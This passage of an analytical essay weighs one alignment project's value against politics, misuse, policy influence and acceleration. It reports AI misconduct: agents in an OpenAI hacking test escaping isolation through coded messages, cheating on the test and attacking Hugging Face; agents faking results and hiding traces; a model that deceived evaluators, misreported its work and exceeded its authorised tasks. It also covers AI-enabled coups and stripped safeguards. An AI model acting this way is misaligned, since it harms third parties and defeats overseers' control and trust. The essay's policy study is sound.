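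As Großmann points out, "aligned" means something different in each of these experiments, and nobody showed that any single agent was fully aligned to begin with. This is a serious limitation, because if each agent in Shen's organisations already had a slight tendency to put profit before ethics, the group may have amplified it, and better alignment of each agent would then also help the group. De Marzo's definition of alignment is also very different from doing what people intend, since an agent can change its mind under peer pressure without disobeying anyone. Still, the studies show that good behaviour by one model is weak evidence that a group of them will behave well.

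The claim doesn't really depend on these experiments. A hundred companies could fish the same lake, each with an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. If every owner wants the largest catch, the lake will soon be empty, even though every AI has obeyed its owner. Großmann says that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group doesn't inherit alignment from its members. Aligning the whole group only moves the problem up a level, because the group then has to deal with other groups, institutions and changing incentives.

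He concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures and can't replace them. That is hard to dispute, but alignment could do a lot of good even if it leaves political problems unsolved.

A defender of alignment research might object that it is supposed to prevent catastrophes, and that the harms in Großmann's examples are much smaller. Großmann replies that we can't identify all catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can interact and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. This is true, but it doesn't help the researcher make her estimate. Biased patrols and flooded offices are real harms, but they would change the probability of an existential catastrophe only if they could lead to one.

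### How aligned AI could still end in catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes such a path. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People influence them visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly by doing the work they need done. Companies need people who can produce things and people who can afford to buy them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

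Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this limits what a government can do to them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by oil revenue partly show what happens when a government depends less on its people. Such a state doesn't need much tax from its citizens, so it can listen to them less and buy the loyalty of those whose support it needs.

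If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, a company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals and planners falls behind its rivals. Wages shrink as a share of income and tax comes mostly from AI profits, so the government has less reason to educate its people or to care what they think. AI surveillance might also let the government stop protests before they start. In the milder version of this scenario, people are richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources.

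Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income, could shift the problem instead of solving it. People would keep their purchasing power, but they would rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

They say explicitly that this drift can happen even if every AI system follows the goals it was given, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls before it can replace most workers, most of the argument no longer holds.

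Successful alignment also raises a difficulty for the scenario, because if AI systems do what their owners want, power stays with the owners, who are people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for anyone to oversee, so that even owners lose control in practice. This is plausible for today's methods but becomes less convincing as alignment improves. If owners do keep control, a small number of people own nearly all the productive systems and everyone else has little to bargain with. That is still a terrible outcome for most of humanity, though a different one from people losing control to AI.

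*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that if companies develop AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, they will in effect train it to pursue growth, and a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion. This argument combines two dangers. The AI might pursue growth against its developers' wishes, which would be a form of misalignment that technical research might well prevent. It might instead faithfully serve a company bent on growth, in which case it would be aligned in the technical sense, and better alignment would only make the company more effective at pursuing it.

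The proposed remedies are mostly political, such as capping data centres' energy use and turning the leading AI companies into non-profits. One remedy, *satisficing*, is partly technical. It means meeting several minimum requirements at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme, and a researcher could try to build systems that work this way.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote the 2023 *Science* article that called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. In the abstract, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, they note that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. If "safety" comes to mean the problems that a technical programme can solve, other problems may lose money and staff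 even though nobody has decided that they are unimportant.

Lazar and Nelson want a *sociotechnical* approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means treating AI's risks as part of the wider social systems AI belongs to. At a later workshop, according to Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar argued for combining deep technical work with an equally solid understanding of incentives and power.

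### When obedient AI serves the wrong people

Some critics go further and argue that successful alignment would make politics worse. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make this case about censorship. The usual definition of alignment does not specify whose intentions an AI system should follow. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

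Because countries disagree about where free speech ends, Ball and Hackemann call a restriction misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They then go through the stages at which a developer can control a model.

| Stage | What a censor can do | Effort | Depth of the change |
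|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove an event or viewpoint before the model learns about it | Very high | Fundamental |
| Training on preferences or written principles | Reward approved answers and refusals | Moderate to high | Lasting, though further training can undo it |
| Controls while the model is running | Add hidden instructions or block answers | Negligible to moderate | Superficial |

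China provides examples of all three. AI companies there filter their training data for forbidden keywords. The national regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. It reportedly also requires them to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Chinese censorship also affects Western models trained on Chinese text, which have been found to censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese.

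Companies can do the same on their own initiative. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and that its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the updates, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led it to give antisemitic answers and praise Hitler.

These cases show that governments and companies already use alignment techniques to control information. They are weaker evidence of how much harm one more alignment project would do. Keyword lists, refusal training and hidden instructions are widely available, and a government that doesn't like a model can ban it, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. A new method could make this control more precise. Grok's antisemitic outbursts made the intervention obvious, whereas a better technique might have shifted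 the model's politics without changing anything else, so that hardly anyone noticed.

Better alignment could also help censors. Some people see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like the software that people in repressive countries use to get around internet censorship. A method that made models immune to jailbreaks would protect the public from criminals, but it would also stop people from bypassing censorship built into a model.

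Ball and Hackemann still don't want alignment research to stop. Badly aligned chatbots have already been linked to several suicides, criminals can exploit models without safeguards, and alignment will matter more as AI acts with less supervision. Instead, they want independent audits, standard tests that outsiders can use to detect censorship in a closed model, and enough competition that users can switch.

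Censorship alone is far from an existential catastrophe, but it could help make a dictatorship permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which AI systems aligned with a dictator's commands take over important state functions, including the army and the bureaucracy. The dictator would then no longer need the cooperation of the people who do those jobs today.

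The danger could also begin inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new AI system before anyone outside the company has seen it. Without proper oversight, members of that group could use it to gather power for themselves. A traditional coup, by contrast, needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk or back out.

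Alignment matters a great deal to such a plot. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about how a small group could seize power with AI, argued that the plotters would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If that is right, an attempted coup with misaligned AI may end with the AI in charge, while the same attempt with aligned AI ends with a human dictator. The researcher's method would then replace one catastrophe with another. It might also encourage plotters who would otherwise have been afraid to rely on the AI. A human dictator is probably still the better outcome, because he presumably wants at least some people alive and dictatorships have sometimes ended.

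#### Two replies

Defenders can answer that a good outcome requires alignment as well as political success. If nobody can make AI do what they intend, parliaments and courts can't either, and laws about how AI should behave will have little effect. If $s$ is the chance of political success, independent of technical success, a method that raises the chance of technical success by $\Delta$ raises the chance of a good outcome by $\Delta \times s$. Technical and political work are therefore each worth more when the other is more likely to succeed. But $s$ may fall if the method also helps dictators, and we can't tell which effect is larger from the fact that alignment is necessary.

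The other reply is that AI needn't obey every order. Developers could train systems to refuse orders to falsify an election result, arrest opposition politicians or hide instructions in the next model. This would restore some of the protection that societies now get from soldiers and officials who say no. It would also be an achievement of alignment research, since a system can only refuse reliably if its training has worked.

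Such training would protect people from ordinary users much better than from whoever controls the model. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can undo this kind of change, and Großmann cites evidence that removing the safety training from openly available models is relatively easy. An executive with unrestricted access could presumably remove it too. Someone also has to decide which orders are illegitimate. The Chinese list of questions that a model must refuse, for example, is an attempt to train AI to reject requests that the government considers illegitimate.

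So refusal needs institutions to back it up. Several people should have to approve any change to a powerful model's training, and outsiders should be able to test whether the model is secretly loyal to someone. A researcher can have some effect on politics through her choice of topic. A method for finding concealed goals in a model could expose an AI that deceives its developers, and perhaps one that an insider has secretly instructed to serve him.

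### Adding politics to the estimate

The two corrections turn the direct effect of the invented project into

$$\text{effect after politics} = \text{direct effect} \times s - \text{misuse}$$

Here $s$ is the probability that politics doesn't bring about a catastrophe anyway, in the cases where the method has prevented one. The researcher sets it at 0.5, which reduces her 20 ppm to 10 ppm. She then subtracts 1 ppm for misuse:

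$$20 \times 0.5 - 1 = 9 \text{ ppm}$$

I use a value as low as 0.5 because the danger of a political catastrophe and the danger from misaligned AI probably go together. Her method matters in worlds where somebody deploys a powerful system that would otherwise have deceived its developers. Those worlds are likely to have reckless companies and weak regulators, so a coup or a slow loss of human influence is also more likely in them than usual. If the two dangers were unrelated and the overall chance of a political catastrophe were 5%, $s$ would be 0.95 and the direct effect would only fall to 19 ppm. Even so, 0.5 may look far too gloomy, since it means that half of the worlds her method rescues are lost in some other way. A more optimistic reader might choose 0.8, which would make the total 15 ppm, and someone convinced by *Gradual Disempowerment* might choose 0.2, which would make it 3 ppm.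 No existing data could settle which value is right.

To estimate misuse, she can start from the 0.4% chance that developers use her method and nobody else would have supplied it. Suppose the chance of a permanent dictatorship that relies on obedient AI is 1%, and that her method would raise this by a fortieth, or 0.025 percentage points. Then

$$0.004 \times 0.00025 = 0.000001$$

or 1 ppm. She should include only dictatorships that her method makes possible, because $s$ already accounts for those that would have happened without it.

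The misuse term would have to be ten times as large to cancel the benefit, which would mean her method raised the chance of such a dictatorship by a quarter instead of a fortieth. This seems unlikely for most alignment projects, since a would-be dictator can already use many other techniques. It is more plausible for a method whose main effect is to make a model permanently loyal to its owner, so that nobody else can retrain it or persuade it to refuse the owner's orders. A test that exposes hidden loyalties might even make such a dictatorship less likely.

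The calculation also assumes that the research can only lower $s$. If a finding about dangerous systems persuaded a government to regulate them, or a company to delay a release, $s$ could rise, and the project would be worth more than 9 ppm.

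## Whether technical findings change decisions by firms and governments

The critic's case partly assumes that one line of technical work hardly affects political decisions. The events of 2026 are a good test of that assumption. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, Anthropic gave outsiders access to its internal systems, Illinois passed a safety law, and the White House decided against regulation. Nearly all of these decisions followed a technical finding, but the findings may not have caused them. A company whose software has just broken into another company will probably switch the software off whether or not anyone has studied why the break-in happened.

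Whether findings change decisions also depends on the kind of technical work. The researcher in the example is developing an *alignment method*. An *evaluation* tests what a system can do or how it tends to behave, often before release, and an *incident investigation* reconstructs why a system misbehaved. Evidence that evaluations change decisions is only weak evidence that alignment methods do.

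### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI models with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and they were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, used that store to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

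METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Only one or two agents were previously thought to have done it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

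OpenAI paused its most advanced training that summer, and it's tempting to give METR the credit. The order of events makes that unlikely:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | METR publishes a report on 44 earlier incidents. A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs the package store and resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
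| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 29 July–16 August | Investigators from METR and Redwood spend six days at OpenAI |
| 18 August | The press reports that OpenAI has paused training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause eight days before METR published its findings. METR had already given OpenAI private reports, which may have had some influence. But OpenAI would probably have paused without METR, since it lists the delay to its training runs as part of its response to the attack, along with locking away the model mainly responsible.

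The events of May suggest that good evidence isn't always enough to change a firm's decisions. A METR report that month documented agents from several companies escaping their test environments, faking results and covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI still began training several new research models in May and June, including the one that later drove the attack. Its own staff had noticed the message board by then, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about it or didn't see what it meant. So there were two accurate warnings before the attack, and OpenAI kept running the tests. One of them apparently failed because it never reached the people in charge, a problem that is easier to fix than leaders not caring about a warning.

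The investigations probably changed OpenAI's diagnosis more than its decision to pause. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. A company that knew only about the break-in might have repaired its network and left the training alone. Besides tighter isolation, OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and much more computing power for monitoring what models write as they reason.

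The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI tightened its security controls and barred internet access when training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

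This incident was much smaller than the one in July, yet OpenAI again stopped training. It may have become more cautious because it now understood how quickly such behaviour could grow. It was also under far more pressure, since it had just told the *New York Times* that its agents had targeted two US government websites. Either way, OpenAI stopped training after an incident both times, and the remedy for the second was mostly ordinary computer security.

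### The model that failed its tests

The best case for technical work is OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

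OpenAI said it scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, not because of an accident involving the model. Without the tests, it would presumably have gone ahead, so the evaluations deserve credit, but they may not have been enough by themselves. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and it came after months of scrutiny. The same scores a year earlier might have led to a release with a warning attached. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers who leave an agent to work unsupervised need it to report truthfully what it did.

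The decision also applied only to this version. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* explains that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and train the next version to behave correctly. An evaluation stopped the release, and an alignment method will help determine when a successor can go out. Here the method helps permit a release, which may or may not be good, since a developer may take more risks with a safer system.

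A test can also change a decision without improving it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. If a dangerous model passes a test, a company that takes evaluations seriously may be worse off than one that ignores them.

### Letting outsiders in

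In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction.

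After OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. METR's later work at OpenAI gave other companies a working example of this. Technical people therefore contributed to both the proposal and the example.

The companies might have invited outsiders anyway. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about existential threats. With no federal regulation expected, outside reviewers were also an obvious way to reassure the public.

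But it matters who the outside evaluators are. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators objected to this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. Without METR, the likely alternative was a friendlier evaluator with weaker publication rights. METR's marginal effect is the difference between having that evaluator and having METR, which could be large if the evaluators ever find something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

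The arrangement is still voluntary, and the companies still choose their reviewers. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### What the companies now propose

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That fits the critic's view that competition determines policy and research has to work within it. OpenAI describes the same pressure, saying that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

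On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says the delay isn't a response to any incident and calls his company's new measures experiments, not permanent commitments. In February the company gave up a written promise to pause, and in November it slowed down without one. This makes written policies a poor guide to what a company will do. It is also hard to identify which finding, if any, led to the delay.

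thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of the company's account of itself. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its hand in ways that outsiders can't easily see. That applies to every case here. A company has good reasons to describe a delay as a response to evidence, or as free choice, when lawyers or a shortage of computing power also played a part.

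Technical results are easier to trace in what the companies now ask governments to do. Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. Hours after he published his second essay, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in alignment and security grows. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan and notes that it does not settle who would enforce the limits.

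Here a research finding has shaped the wording of a policy, and progress in alignment would directly change how strict that policy is. But the policy is only a proposal, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published for its preferred measure of capability because they come from its internal code.

### The White House goes its own way

The critic's strongest example is the US federal government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, seemingly because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The evidence of danger grew a great deal over the next three months, so the rules should have become stricter if policy responded to evidence.

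On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves. The vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's (2026) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

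The signatories agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, a commitment they probably wouldn't have made without the summer's break-ins. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. The break-ins influenced the companies' commitments but had no visible effect on who could enforce them.

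Without the technical evidence, the White House would probably have taken much the same position, perhaps in vaguer terms. Both before and after the attack, the administration wanted AI to develop quickly, and one more alignment paper would hardly have changed that.

### How Illinois wrote its law

Illinois took the opposite course with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The law covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and is strictest for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 these larger developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives are at imminent risk) and pay for a yearly independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. No other state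 requires yearly audits.

Most of the Illinois bill's text came from other laws. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* explains that legislators modelled it on the ones California and New York passed in 2025. Technical ideas such as computing thresholds and tests for catastrophic risk therefore reached Illinois through those earlier laws. Whoever first persuaded a legislature to adopt these ideas had far more influence than anyone who provided further evidence in 2026.

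Illinois went further by requiring audits. An industry group, TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards existed. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said he had talked to legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do such audits. They found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, that could do them, so they kept the requirement. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, also raised concerns. Later amendments addressed these by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect company secrets.

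So the existence of people who could test AI systems, rather than any particular test result or alignment method, helped keep a clause in a law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that at the signing Didech also cited a mass shooting, an attack on a water utility, and Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. By then the text was settled, and the House had passed it by 110 votes to none. No single piece of evidence can have changed the outcome of that vote, although one might have determined whether a clause survived committee.

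### Which kinds of work the evidence credits

Evaluations have the best record of changing decisions. OpenAI shelved a model because of evaluation results, and the people who run evaluations made the Illinois audits and the embedded evaluators possible. Incident investigations rank second, mainly because they changed what companies and the public understood about the July attack. METR's investigation also helped show that outsiders could do such work inside a company.

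There is little sign that alignment methods changed any of these decisions directly. OpenAI used its monitoring techniques to work out what its agents had been doing, and it plans to repair a model that failed its tests by retraining it. The lack of adequate methods did have an influence. OpenAI wrote in a report on misalignment that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Florida's attorney general then used the company's talk of slowing down against it, asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A researcher who shows convincingly that a popular method fails may therefore have more political influence than one who makes a method slightly better.

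The incidents were probably more persuasive than any research. METR's report in May described many of the behaviours that agents showed in July, but the pauses came only after a real company had been attacked. The July attack was also larger and involved a newer model, so this isn't a clean comparison. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators used the same words in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adding that it might be the last one we get.

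Research and incidents aren't fully separate, though, because the attack happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see what its models could do. In a sense this was the most persuasive evaluation of the year, but it persuaded people by harming a third party. Anyone who counts the pauses that followed as a benefit of evaluations should also count the break-in as a harm.

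Investigations also determine what people learn from an incident. People could more easily have treated the attack as an isolated malfunction if they had gone on believing that one or two agents were responsible, when in fact several hundred had divided up the work.

### What these cases can't show about one project

These cases all come from a few months of unusual attention to AI safety, and people remember findings that came before a decision much better than findings that led to none. To correct for this, a researcher could list every evaluation of a certain kind from the past two years and count how many a company or government cited when it changed its plans. The list should include METR's 44 incidents as well as the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra.

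The influence also belongs mostly to organisations. METR could investigate OpenAI within days of the attack because it had already run pilot projects with the largest developers and earned some trust. A newcomer with equally good ideas would not have had that access. By late September there was also so much evidence of misbehaving agents that one more finding would have made little difference.

A changed decision does not necessarily lower risk. Nobody knows whether an 11-day pause reduced the probability of existential catastrophe. It may only have delayed the same training until October, under somewhat better security.

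### Adding a policy term to the estimate

The researcher still needs a number for the chance that her work improves a decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she produces a usable result, as before. If she does, there is a 10% chance that a company or government is considering a decision on which the result bears, and a 20% chance that it then tips that decision:

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.001$$

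That is 1 in 1,000. If the decision lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, the policy term is

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

or 1 ppm. It brings the running total for the project from 9 to 10 ppm. She shouldn't multiply this term by $s$, the allowance for political catastrophes that would happen anyway, because the 0.1 percentage point is already the fall in total risk from every cause.

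Both numbers are guesses, and 1 in 1,000 may be too high for an alignment method, because such methods seem to have had little influence on the decisions of 2026. A fall of 0.1 percentage point is also a lot for one decision, since by McAleese's estimate it equals about five weeks of work by the entire field. A short pause probably achieves much less, but a binding law that kept dangerous models from release could achieve more.

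The policy term could matter much more for a different project. If she were developing an evaluation that a large company had already agreed to use before each release, her chance of changing such a decision might be 1 in 100, and the policy term would be 10 ppm, equal to the total for her present project. The term could also be negative if her result was likely to reassure a company that ought to be worried.

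## Counting the time by which the work speeds up AI

The researcher's running total of 10 ppm leaves out a side effect of her work. A method that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Suppose a bank won't let an AI agent handle payments because the agent sometimes ignores its instructions. If her method fixes that, the bank becomes a customer, investors see the extra revenue, and the developer can afford a larger training run. Dangerous capabilities then arrive a little sooner, and everyone has less time to prepare for them. *Acceleration* is how much sooner a project makes those capabilities arrive.

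Alignment work can also raise capabilities without any help from investors. People prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, so training a model towards human preferences can partly mean making it smarter. Researchers' skills can also speed up AI, since someone who joins an AI company to work on safety may spend months building training software that the whole company uses.

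### The dispute over RLHF

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it began as alignment research and became part of ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare some of a language model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*. The reward model scores the language model's new answers during training, so people don't have to judge every one.

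Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. He was mainly interested in what should come after RLHF. People who reward an AI for answers they like will also reward answers that only look good, so he wanted ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, such methods learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered that impractical. Somebody had to show that RLHF, the basic version, worked before anyone could try the harder methods or find out how the basic one fails.

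In the comments, Christiano said the most compelling argument against this benefit was that researchers could have worked on something else until companies built RLHF for their own reasons, because most of the follow-up work didn't succeed until models were larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. He had expected debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need.

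He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because developers could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would build it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He didn't consider this trivial, and put himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, though not among the top ten.

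One commenter thought this was far too low. They estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter argued that RLHF was mostly responsible, since it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In the years between those two releases, the only other capabilities-focused company to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

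Christiano answered that ChatGPT came as a shock because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He gave more credit to the free and simple chat window and to a better underlying model, and thought that a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also objected that if every product launch, better chip and management decision gets credit on this scale, the total is far more than the variation in AI investment to be explained.

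The disagreement shrank once they compared definitions. The commenter was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of that size, and guessed that it could bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it one to four weeks closer. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go directly into building very general AI and because the race might matter a great deal. The commenter also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

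All of these numbers are guesses, and nobody can check what would have happened if ChatGPT hadn't been released in 2022. The evidence at the time was mixed on how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate answers that people had rated highly and a slightly later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But the two models may also have differed in their other training data. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the commenter took this as a sign that imitation alone doesn't produce a sellable product. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it kept repeating itself in a way that older models without RLHF didn't.

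#### What has become clearer since 2023

According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), all the leading developers now put a lot of effort into alignment techniques such as RLHF. This fits Christiano's claim that somebody would have built RLHF anyway, but it doesn't tell us when. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gives some support to his view that the underlying model matters more than the preference training. On a benchmark of how well models hold a conversation, some of the best models without any chat training did better than many models that had it.

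Other evidence suggests that alignment now matters more to sales than it did then. In 2022 a company could do very well with a chatbot that often made things up. In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond its authorised tasks, and a method that fixed this in time might have let OpenAI sell the model months earlier. So even if Christiano was right about 2017–2020, an equally good method might speed up AI more today.

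The claim that others would have built RLHF anyway weakens the case that the work did good as well as the case that it did harm. One commenter remembered people who worked on RLHF arguing both that it hardly sped up AI and that it might never have happened without them. Another concluded that the work was either neutral, because somebody else would have done it, or harmful, because nobody else would have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to get something done sooner, and that people have to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits before calling the work harmful.

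He is right, but the same answer applies to the harm. Suppose somebody else would have published the researcher's method six months later, and the first really dangerous system is still five years away. Her project then does nothing to make that system safer, because its developers would have had the method anyway. But companies will have sold better products for six months and put the money into larger models. If somebody else is about to find a method, the benefit can disappear completely while some of the acceleration remains.

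### Whether a delay would only postpone the problem

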